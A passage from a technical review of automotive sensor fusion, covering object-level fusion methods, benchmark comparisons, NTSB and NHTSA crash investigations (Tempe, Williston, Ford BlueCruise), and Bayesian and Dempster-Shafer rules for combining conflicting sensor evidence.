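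### Sending scores as well as objects

One remedy is to keep object-level fusion but send scores and weak candidates too. ProbEn, a method that Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, combines scores with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(y | x₁) p(y | x₂) / p(y)

Here y is the class, x₁ and x₂ are the two sensors' data, and p(y) is the prior probability of the class. With three sensors, the program divides by p(y) twice, because each sensor's score already includes the prior. In the example above, multiplying the three sensors' odds without dividing gives 0.4³ = 0.064, a probability of 6%, so three sensors that agree would make an obstacle look less likely than any one of them does alone. Dividing twice by the prior odds of 0.05 gives the correct odds of 25.6.

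Many programs average the scores instead. Chen and colleagues give an example in which both cameras detect one person, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70, and only one camera detects a second person, with a score of 0.85. Averaging gives the first person 0.75, below the second, even though both cameras detected the first. Chen and colleagues' method, ProbEn, gives the first person 0.90, assuming equal priors. ProbEn leaves out any camera that has no detection. This avoids counting a blinded camera as evidence of an empty road, but it also discards the evidence when a camera with a clear view detects nothing.

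Chen and colleagues found that assuming equal priors worked almost as well as using the real ones, perhaps because detector scores are not true probabilities. Pang and colleagues found that one lidar detector's scores between 0 and 1 were such poor estimates of probability that using its raw scores on a logarithmic scale instead raised average precision after fusion from 82.96 to 84.09.

CLOCs, the method of Pang and colleagues, learns the combination rule from data. It takes the candidates from a camera detector and a lidar detector before non-maximum suppression, with very low score thresholds or none, and projects each lidar box into the camera image. For every overlapping pair, it records the amount of overlap, the two scores and the object's distance. A network with only about 2,100 parameters turns these into a new score for the lidar box. If no camera box overlaps a lidar box, CLOCs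 enters −1 for the missing values, so the network can distinguish a missing camera detection from a very weak one.

On KITTI's test set, CLOCs raised the average precision of SECOND, a lidar detector, from 72.55 to 78.45 for cars of moderate difficulty. When results on separate recordings were split by distance, the gain was largest at 40 to 50 metres, where lidar points are sparse. PV-RCNN, a stronger lidar detector with fewer errors to correct, improved only from 80.28 to 80.67. CLOCs can raise the score of a weak lidar box but, as with ordinary object lists, it cannot add a box for an object that only the camera detected.

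Sending every candidate loses much of the bandwidth saved by sending object lists. A list of fifty objects, each described by twenty 4-byte numbers, takes up 4 kilobytes, about a thousandth of an uncompressed colour image of 1600 by 900 pixels. All of SECOND's candidates, at eight numbers each, would take up 2.3 megabytes, more than half as much as the image. Keeping only the 2,000 highest-scoring candidates cuts this to 64 kilobytes. Beuck and colleagues did this to save disk space, and the shortened list still had a roughly matching box for 85% of cars 100 to 200 metres away in their validation recordings, but for only 59% in another set of recordings.

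Beuck and colleagues built CLOCs-R, a successor to CLOCs that adds radar evidence to each lidar box, such as the number and speed of nearby radar returns. Before adding radar, they reproduced the original CLOCs results on KITTI, then tested CLOCs on daytime, clear-weather recordings from aiMotive, a dataset with labels out to about 200 metres. CLOCs raised average precision from 66.4 to 69.3 at 30 to 50 metres, but lowered it from 45.8 to 42.4 beyond 50 metres. Adding radar raised the score beyond 50 metres only to 42.8.

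The camera data seem to have caused much of the loss, since deleting all camera candidates raised the long-range score of the version without radar to 44.4. At 100 to 200 metres, the camera detector's boxes matched only 32% of the cars. Beuck and colleagues recovered most of the loss by changing the network to correct the lidar score rather than replace it, which gave scores of 44.8 without radar and 45.1 with it. They made this change after seeing the validation results, though they selected it on other recordings.

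These figures probably understate what radar can add. CLOCs-R uses radar only to rescore lidar boxes, so radar cannot add a car that lidar missed. In one set of recordings, 49% of the cars at 100 to 200 metres had no lidar points. The test also left out night and rain. In the aiMotive developers' own tests, which Beuck and colleagues cite, adding radar to lidar raised the night score beyond 75 metres from 46.4 to 55.0, but reduced accuracy in heavy rain.

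Late fusion does better with rare objects. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023), in a version that includes comparisons from 2026, merges camera boxes with lidar boxes and reaches a mean average precision of 57.0 on a nuScenes test with both common and rare classes. FOMO-3D, a 2025 method designed for rare classes, scored 54.6, and CCF, a 2026 detector, scored 47.1. The networks differ, so the gaps do not measure the effect of the fusion stage alone. Training the detectors separately could also help, because each can learn from single-sensor datasets, which Chen and colleagues point out are often far larger than those with matched data from several sensors.

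### Tests of different fusion stages on the same data

Chen and colleagues compared all three stages on KAIST, a set of street scenes recorded with a colour and a thermal camera. They measured the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine settings that allowed between 0.01 and 1 false detection per image.

| Method | Day, % missed | Night, % missed | All, % missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera only | 14.56 | 27.42 | 18.67 |
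| Thermal camera only | 24.59 | 7.76 | 18.99 |
| Raw-data fusion | 26.30 | 6.61 | 19.36 |
| Feature-level fusion | 17.55 | 9.30 | 14.48 |
| Object-level, average score | 21.51 | 15.46 | 19.42 |
| Object-level, higher score | 13.25 | 6.42 | 10.78 |
| Object-level, ProbEn | 9.93 | 5.41 | 8.50 |

Object-level fusion had the lowest miss rate, but only with a suitable rule for combining scores. Raw-data fusion received everything both cameras recorded, yet by day it missed far more pedestrians than the colour camera alone. The networks had failed to use some of the available information. The data-processing inequality allows this because it doesn't guarantee that a network will use all the information in its input.

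The comparison changed the network as well as the fusion stage, because ProbEn combined the outputs of two complete detectors while the feature-level network joined its two streams into one. GAFF, a more elaborate feature-level network, had a miss rate of 6.48% on the same benchmark, lower than ProbEn's. When Chen and colleagues used ProbEn to merge GAFF's detections with those of their colour and thermal detectors, the rate fell to 5.14%. KAIST also made matching unusually easy because a beam splitter gave both cameras the same view, whereas a camera and a radar do not share a view in this way.

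Stäcker (2025), in the dissertation *Radar-Camera Fusion with Deep Neural Networks for Automotive Object Detection*, tested where in a network to combine radar data with camera data. The starting network, based on the earlier CRF-Net, had eleven points where radar data could enter, from the raw image to the layers just before the final boxes. During training, a pruning method repeatedly removed the point whose radar data had the least influence on the next layer. The test used the front camera and radar recordings in the nuScenes dataset and scored the network's boxes in the image.

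| Network | Mean average precision | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 34.75 | 43.24 |
| Radar added at all eleven points | 32.93 | 46.42 |
| Radar added at the two best points | 36.78 | 50.53 |

The night score gives more weight to common classes, so it is not comparable with the overall score. The two best points for adding radar were in the middle of the network. Adding it at all eleven points made the overall result worse than using no radar, although it still helped at night. The best version also spread each radar return sideways across the image to reflect the uncertainty in its angle, and weighted it by the strength of the reflection. Some of the gain over the eleven-point version may come from this better input rather than from the choice of fusion points.

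Stäcker left object-level fusion out of the comparison, so the results do not measure how much information is lost when a sensor reports only finished objects. Every version, even the one that fused the data earliest, also lacked radar returns too weak to pass a detection threshold, because nuScenes supplies radar points rather than the full grid of distance against speed.

*CoVeRaP* (2025), a study of radars on cooperating vehicles, found that fusing features worked better than merging finished boxes at every level of overlap required between a predicted box and the true one. The advantage was largest at required overlaps of 70 to 90%, which suggests that merging boxes loses information about an object's shape and position even when it finds the object. The vehicles all used radar, so the comparison does not cover disagreements between different kinds of sensor.

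None of these tests compares all three fusion stages using camera, lidar and radar data from one car. The KAIST results favour object lists and the *CoVeRaP* results favour features, but both results depend on the networks and rules the researchers chose.

Raw-data fusion can be less accurate than a single sensor when the images are misaligned. Chen and colleagues also used FLIR, a dataset whose colour and thermal images do not line up. Raw-data fusion scored 78.80 in average precision, slightly below the 79.24 of the thermal camera alone, while feature-level fusion scored 80.53. The 2025 survey *All You Need for Object Detection* likewise describes feature-level fusion as less sensitive to calibration than raw-data fusion.

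Combining object lists tolerates some misalignment between sensors because the program matches whole boxes rather than individual points or pixels. An angle error of half a degree shifts an object 50 metres away by 0.44 metres. Two sensors' boxes for a car 1.8 metres wide would still share about 61% of the total width they cover. For a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide, the boxes would share only 15%, and a program that requires 50% overlap would list one person as two.

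### Richer lists and standard interfaces

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023) gives a commercial reason for a standard format. Suppliers can develop and test a sensor once and reuse that work with different fusion units. The standard can also reduce the loss of information by letting sensors send more than a list of boxes. Besides reports of free space, the 2023 edition added covariances between errors and links from an object back to the detections behind it. The general part of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026) also includes a free-space probability for individual detections. Suppliers still have to fill in these fields, and the format cannot restore candidates that a sensor's software has already deleted.

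ASAM's *open_simulation_interface* (2022), a data format for simulated driving, shows how an object list can record uncertainty about class. A detected object can have several candidate classes, with probabilities that add up to one, and a separate probability that it exists. The van with the photograph could then be listed as almost certain to exist, but with an uncertain class.

Recording which detectors found an object also helps. In *Complementary and situation sensitive object detection*, Boschmann and Söffker ran four lidar detectors on nuScenes and grouped the results by how many detectors reported each object. Average precision for cars was 97.2% where all four agreed and below 7% where only one reported a car. All four used the same lidar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a lidar and a radar.

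Keeping a separate object list for each sensor makes faults easier to trace. If the merged list omits a lorry, engineers can check whether the camera, lidar or radar detector missed it, or whether the fusion program deleted it. Stäcker notes that this makes late fusion easier to validate, and that raw-data fusion makes single components hard to replace because the whole chain depends on several sensors. Separate processing also allows independent safety channels, though separate software does not guarantee independent errors.

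Some designs combine finished objects with raw sensor data. *Cross-Level Sensor Fusion with Object Lists via Transformer for 3D Object Detection* (2025) feeds an object list and a raw camera image into one network. The network uses the list to decide where to look, but can still find objects in the image that the list omits. This suits a car whose radar supplier provides only objects, and it clearly outperformed a camera-only network on nuScenes. But no public dataset contained real object lists, so the researchers made artificial ones from the true boxes by introducing errors, misses and ghost objects. Real detectors tend to fail repeatedly on the same difficult objects, a pattern that random errors may not reproduce.

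The argument for object lists is strongest when vehicles must send data to each other. According to *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of cooperative driving, the small messages put little load on the radio link and still work fairly well when packets are lost. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends fusing features within a car, sending object lists between cars, and fusing raw data only where the safety case requires it.

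## What crash investigations show about disagreeing sensors

The tests described so far score fusion software on recorded drives. Crash investigations also show how a disagreement between sensors affects the rest of the car, from how the software labels an object to how the car brakes. One of the most detailed investigations examined a self-driving test car that struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

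The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted to drive itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. It was going about 45 mph (20 metres per second) at night when the woman pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from Uber's data.

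### The Tempe timeline

The car had one lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash, and the software reported no sensor failure during the trip. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. In it, "other" is the software's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
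| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
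| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted each object's path from a goal typical of its class and from its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

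Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's tracking history. As its classification of a woman walking across the road changed, it therefore misjudged her velocity, treating her as either stationary or moving along the next lane. In both cases, it predicted that she would not cross the car's path.

The history helped little even when the software used it. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough to restore some history, but the software still predicted movement along the lane, probably because the history was so short. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about 40 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds after the label changed to "vehicle", and 14 centimetres in the 0.1 seconds after it changed to "bicycle". Over the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency, the same pace covers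 about 6 metres, enough to show clearly that the person was moving.

A correct label alone would not have been enough to predict the crossing, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in Tempe.

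### How the software chose between sensors

Uber's software used all three types of sensor to classify objects. According to the NTSB, it had a "prioritization schema" that favoured some tracking methods over others and considered how recent each observation was. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds that more recent detections received higher priority. Neither document says how the sensors were ranked or how much recency counted. Since every label from 5.2 seconds before impact onwards came from the lidar, the lidar probably ranked above the radar.

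Only one entry in the timeline shows two sensors disagreeing. At 5.6 seconds the radar detected a vehicle and estimated its speed, and 0.4 seconds later the lidar detected an unknown object whose velocity the software could not determine. All the later changes were from one lidar classification to another. The Tempe crash therefore mostly involved inconsistent output from one sensor over time, in software that kept no memory from one classification to the next.

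The NTSB does not explain what happened to the radar's speed estimate after the lidar took over. The software treated the lidar's object as new, so it may have failed to associate that object with the radar's. It may instead have matched the two and replaced the radar's track with the lidar's, or kept the radar's estimate without using it for prediction. These faults would need different repairs. A wider association gate might fix a failed match, while a replaced track would need a rule that keeps the speed from one sensor when the class comes from another.

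The radar's speed measurement might not have helped much in any case, because someone crossing ahead of the car moves toward or away from it very slowly. A record of her changing position would have been more useful.

The camera's part is also unclear. The NTSB writes in its analysis that lidar, radar and camera all detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, but the report's table lists only a radar detection at that time and attributes no label to the camera at any time. In the recording from the self-driving system's forward camera, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. The camera network may have detected her earlier than a person watching the recording can, but its output has not been published.

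### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed (the jerk limit).

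The software responded with "action suppression", holding back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. This is the usual trade-off between false braking and missed obstacles.

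After the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The earlier errors left the car much less distance in which to stop. It was about 107 metres away when the radar first detected her, so steady braking of less than 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. By the start of the emergency, it was about 22 metres away, calculated from the recorded speeds, and would have needed to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared.

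The jerk limit hindered braking too, in addition to the suppressed second. Under this limit, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, longer than the time left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. With the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted later, and the same maximum braking, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h.

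The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which used a camera and radar, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car. Uber and Volvo said this was because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The NTSB reports that it began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, it tested the braking rule more than perception at night. It still suggests that the car could have avoided the crash even after detecting her late, if the software had braked at once.

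### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed road testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and used them to predict its path. The software could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of an impact. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and set a rule for which system had priority.

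Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber told the NTSB that the new version correctly classified the woman from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

This result does not show that keeping the history alone would have prevented the crash. The new version had several other changes, and it recognised her as a pedestrian, so the simulation did not test how it would handle the same run of changing labels. A more informative test would have added only the retained history to the old software. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing action suppression, but at that stage it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), where stopping distances are much shorter than at 45 mph (72 km/h).

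The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, not sensor fusion. She failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her mobile phone was distracting her, and she had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators calculated that a driver who applied full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection could have stopped before reaching the pedestrian.

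The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In a separate finding, the NTSB said Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limits, including the failure to classify the woman and predict her path.

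### Williston and the rule that both sensors must agree

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S struck the side of a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car was traveling at 74 mph (119 km/h) using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The weather was clear, and the car neither warned the driver nor braked.

The car's emergency braking combined a forward camera with a radar. After the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, examined the system. Its *ODI Resume* (2017) states that automatic braking "requires agreement from both sensor systems". The NTSB's report on the crash describes a narrower rule. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar detected it too. Under either description,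 a radar detection alone would not have triggered the brakes.

The published evidence does not show that the radar detected the trailer but was overruled because the camera did not detect it. Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables, and nothing in them indicated that the car had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The investigators document no separate radar return, and the camera images they recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event.

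NHTSA explains that neither sensor system was designed for this kind of crash. The camera's processing chip recognised vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, and the side of a trailer was not a target in that set. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the trailer was crossing. If neither system reported a target, both sensors made the same mistake, and a rule for resolving disagreements would not have helped.

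Other manufacturers' cars had the same limitation as Tesla's. On a test track, neither a Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to crossing vehicles. Up to the 2016 model year, none of the manufacturers that NHTSA contacted had designed their emergency braking to respond to crossing vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect.

As in Tempe, investigators attributed the crash mainly to human error. ISHN's *Driver errors, overreliance on automation, led to fatal Tesla crash* reports the NTSB's finding that the truck driver failed to yield and that the car driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. The NTSB also found that the system's design allowed that overreliance.

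### The Ford crashes of 2024

No official crash record from 2024 to 2026 appears to document a disagreement between sensors and give each sensor's output. The closest is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. One hit a stationary car in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, and the other hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, eight days later. Neither Ford braked, and three people died in the two crashes.

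The circumstances resemble the motorway example, in which a car approaches a stationary object at 108 km/h. Ford's emergency braking acts on detections that combine camera and radar data. Each detection has a confidence level from 0 to 5, and the system brakes only at 5. A collision warning requires less, and radar alone can trigger one if the object is moving.

Ford's adaptive cruise control normally slows the car for traffic ahead, but above 65 mph (105 km/h) it does not respond to stationary vehicles. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge supports for stopped vehicles. In the motorway example, the cruise control would therefore not slow the car even if the camera and radar agreed.

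The car in Philadelphia recorded data every 0.2 seconds for the last two seconds before impact. It was travelling at about 32 metres per second, so the first stopped car was about 64 metres ahead two seconds before impact. At that point, the combined camera and radar record contained only a moving vehicle about 5 metres to the right. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it contained no vehicle. At 0.4 seconds, a stationary vehicle appeared in the record 15 metres ahead with a confidence of 0, and the confidence was still 0 at impact. The software requested a collision warning only in the final 0.2 seconds and never requested emergency braking.

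The forward camera system reported no threat throughout, although the combined record included a stationary object. It may be that only the radar detected the car. But the camera may have detected it without classifying it as a threat, or both sensors may have detected it too late for the confidence to rise. The published data include the camera's output and the combined output but not the radar's, so they do not show which of these happened.

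A low-resolution camera image from one second before impact shows a vehicle about 30 metres ahead, while the combined sensor record contained no vehicle at that moment. Either the camera's recognition software or the fusion step must have dropped it, but the available data do not show which. Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles moments earlier, and Ford listed nearby manoeuvres, darkness and high speed among the conditions that make a confident detection less likely.

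Investigators had even less data from the San Antonio crash. The module that should have stored the detections and their confidence levels recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond. In San Antonio, it also named the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor.

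US rules do not require cars to record data from driver-assistance systems. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require this for new cars with partial automation. The data it listed include whether the systems were available and engaged, what alerts they gave and what faults they had. The list omits each sensor's separate detections, which investigators would need to establish that two sensors had disagreed.

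## Combining contradictory evidence with probabilities and belief masses

Ford's emergency braking combines camera and radar evidence into one confidence level. Any such system needs a rule for handling conflicting evidence, and most published rules come from one of two theories. Probability theory gives each possibility a single number, while Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, also uses a separate number for what the evidence leaves undecided.

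### Bayes' rule in an occupancy grid

Both theories are easiest to follow in an occupancy grid, an overhead map that divides the area around the car into small cells and stores the probability that each cell is occupied. Every sensor updates the cells it covers, so the software can combine lidar and radar data without first deciding which detections belong to the same object.

*Occupancy Grids* (Elfes, 2013) reviews the method, which Elfes introduced in the 1980s. Every cell starts with a 0.5 probability of being occupied. With a perfect range sensor, a return from 40 metres sets the cell at 40 metres to 1 and the cells in front of it to 0. The cells behind it stay at 0.5 because the sensor cannot measure past the object. Real sensors give less extreme values.

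Grid software usually stores the log-odds of the probability p:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has a log-odds of 0, and each independent reading adds its log-odds to the total. Suppose the lidar data give a cell a 0.1 probability of being occupied and the radar data give it 0.9. The log-odds are −2.2 and +2.2, which add to 0, so the combined probability is 0.5.

An occupancy grid can store the same probability for a cell that no sensor has observed and a cell where the sensors disagree, even though the two call for different responses. Another look may settle whether the unobserved cell is occupied, while a disagreement may mean that a sensor is faulty or blinded.

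A simple remedy is to store the number of readings alongside the log-odds. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, included such a count in their tests and found, as expected, that it did not change the occupancy estimates. The count distinguishes a cell with no readings from a cell with two, but it can't distinguish two strong, contradictory readings from two vague ones.

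Some grids avoid the cancellation by favouring "occupied". *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning* (Schumann, Wodtko and colleagues, 2024) describes two standard ways to merge the maps of several sensors. One takes the highest probability, here 0.9, and the other calculates 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), here 0.91. Both rules guard against one sensor missing an obstacle, but a single radar ghost can then block the lane, however clearly the lidar measures open road.

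### Evidence that the grid counts twice

Adding log-odds is correct only if the readings have independent errors. In their main tests, Berlenko and Krinkin added 2 to a cell's log-odds for each lidar hit and subtracted 0.5 each time a beam passed through it. One hit then raises the probability that the cell is occupied from 0.5 to 0.88, and five hits raise it to 0.99995, where the software caps it. A lidar that turns ten times a second reaches that cap in half a second.

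However, five hits on the same cloud of spray are not independent evidence. If the first hit was an error, the next four probably are too, and the correct probability may still be close to 0.88. The error also disappears slowly. A cell at the cap needs 20 sweeps without a hit to return to 0.5. That takes two seconds, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. Berlenko and Krinkin chose these values for indoor robots, and a carmaker would choose others, but any grid that adds up repeated readings has this problem.

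Sensors that fail together cause the same false certainty. Suppose fog hides a lorry from both the camera and the lidar, and each wrongly gives the cell a 0.1 probability of being occupied, while the radar correctly gives it 0.9. Adding all three log-odds gives a combined probability of 0.1, because the two sensors that failed outweigh the one that works. If the software halves the camera and lidar log-odds before adding them, it counts their reports as a single piece of evidence, and the result is 0.5. This method is the counterpart of covariance intersection for probabilities.

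*Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) notes that most grids also treat neighbouring cells as independent. Elfes assumed this because a square grid with m cells on each side has 2 to the power m² possible states, far too many to calculate with. The assumption suits lidar better than radar. A distant radar detection can cover cells across several lanes, and it means that at least one of those cells is occupied. A grid of independent cells cannot store that information, so it spreads the evidence over all of them.

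### Belief masses and Dempster's rule

Dempster-Shafer theory divides a total of 1 among sets of possibilities, and each set's share is called its belief mass. A grid cell has three masses: one for "occupied", one for "free", and one for "occupied or free", which means unknown. A cell that no sensor has observed has masses of 0, 0 and 1.

The usual way to turn masses into a probability is to split the unknown mass equally between the possibilities. A radar report with 0.8 on "occupied" and 0.2 on "unknown" becomes a 0.9 probability of "occupied", and a lidar report with 0.8 on "free" and 0.2 on "unknown" becomes a 0.1 probability of "occupied". These are the two reports that cancelled out above.

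Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one sensor by every mass from the other and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common:

| | Radar: occupied, 0.8 | Radar: unknown, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar: free, 0.8 | Nothing in common, 0.64 | Free, 0.16 |
| Lidar: unknown, 0.2 | Occupied, 0.16 | Unknown, 0.04 |

The products with nothing in common add up to the conflict mass, K, which is 0.64 here. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 1 − K so that the masses again add up to 1. In general, for any set A that is not empty:

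m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

Dividing by 0.36 gives 0.44 for "occupied", 0.44 for "free" and 0.11 for "unknown". These masses differ clearly from those of an unobserved cell, which are 0, 0 and 1. Both cells still convert to a probability of 0.5, so the distinction helps only if the software that plans the car's path receives the masses rather than the probability.

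The unknown mass alone is a poor indicator of disagreement between sensors. Berlenko and Krinkin proved that under Dempster's rule it shrinks with every informative reading, even one that contradicts all the others. If the lidar and radar above each repeat their report once, and the software treats the repeats as new evidence, the unknown mass falls to 0.02, leaving 0.49 each for "occupied" and "free", although the sensors disagree as much as before. To detect contradictions, software has to compare the masses for "occupied" and "free", or save K before the division removes it.

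K can also be high when no sensor is wrong. When a car drives into a cell that was empty a moment ago, the new reading conflicts with the old ones. According to Berlenko and Krinkin, Julien Moras and colleagues used this conflict in 2011 to detect moving objects.

Like the addition of log-odds, Dempster's rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are separate, so two copies of one report with 0.8 on "occupied" combine to 0.96. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) introduced a "cautious rule" for sources that may overlap. Under this rule, the two copies combine to 0.8.

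### Zadeh's counterexample

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which Dempster's rule gives an absurd answer. His example involved two doctors and three diseases, but it can be adapted to a camera and a lidar classifying a roadside object. In this version, the camera software assigns a mass of 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "pole", while the lidar software assigns 0.99 to "vehicle" and 0.01 to "pole".

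"Pole" is the only class with support from both sensors, and the product of its masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All other combinations conflict, so K is 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − K gives "pole" a mass of 1, which means complete certainty in a class that was very unlikely according to both sensors. This mistake is dangerous because a pedestrian or a vehicle, unlike a pole, may move into the car's path.

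Replacing masses with probabilities does not help, because neither report has any mass on "unknown", and in that case Dempster's rule is the same calculation as Bayes' rule with equal priors.

Researchers have proposed many repairs, which differ mainly in what they do with K. For the camera and lidar above, they give:

| Rule | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Pole | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
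| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Discounting at 0.9, then Dempster's rule | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0 |

Yager's rule moves all of the conflicting mass K to "unknown". This avoids false certainty but discards useful information, because both sensors assigned very little belief to "pole". A variant by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade keeps that information by moving each conflicting mass to the set of classes involved. "Pedestrian or vehicle" then receives 0.98, which may be enough for the car to slow down.

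Discounting adjusts each sensor's report before the software combines them. *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning* (2025) gives the usual formula, which multiplies every mass by the sensor's reliability r and adds 1 − r to "unknown". At a reliability of 0.9, the camera's masses become 0.891 for "pedestrian", 0.009 for "pole" and 0.1 for "unknown". The unknown mass allows for the possibility that the camera is wrong, so "vehicle" keeps some mass when the software multiplies the reports together.

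Florentin Smarandache and Jean Dezert developed proportional redistribution. One version, called PCR5 in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, divides the mass of each conflict between the classes that caused it, in proportion to their original masses. The conflict between "pedestrian" and "vehicle" is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, and each class gets half. The conflict between "pedestrian" and "pole" is 0.0099, and "pedestrian" gets 99% of that. According to *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, the result in cases like this one is close to a plain average of the two reports. The result also has no mass on "unknown", so later software receives an even split with no sign of how strongly the sensors disagreed.

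When there are more than two reports, the results of Yager's rule and proportional redistribution depend on the order in which the reports are combined, unlike the result of Dempster's rule. Suppose a lidar gives a cell 0.8 for "free", while a radar and a camera each give it 0.8 for "occupied", with the rest on "unknown". Under Yager's rule, "occupied" ends up with 0.70 if the software combines lidar and radar first, but only 0.19 if it combines radar and camera first. Software can combine all the reports from one moment in a single step, but if it adds new readings to a grid over time, it still has to process them in some order.

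### Whether the rule or the inputs are at fault

Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that Zadeh's inputs were unreasonable. R Project's *Zadeh Example* follows an argument that R. Haenni made in 2005. A doctor who gives a disease a mass of zero, and puts no mass on "unknown", has ruled it out completely. If both doctors were infallible about what they ruled out, the one remaining disease would be the right answer, however unlikely it first seemed. A more realistic model treats each doctor as having considered only two of the three diseases. Dempster's rule then gives 0.98 to "one of the two main diagnoses", and the disease that both thought unlikely stays unlikely.

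*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* argues that the rule itself is flawed because it lets one source determine the result.

For sensors in cars, a small change to the numbers supports the defence. If the camera software gives 0.98 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to each of the other two classes, and the lidar software does the same with "vehicle", the mass for "pole" falls from 1 to 0.005. The absurd result came from the zeros. A zero implies that the camera network never mistakes a vehicle for a pedestrian, but every detector can make mistakes. Still, trained networks often produce scores very close to zero, so the software needs some protection against them, such as discounting or a minimum probability for every class.

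### Occupancy grids with belief masses in driving

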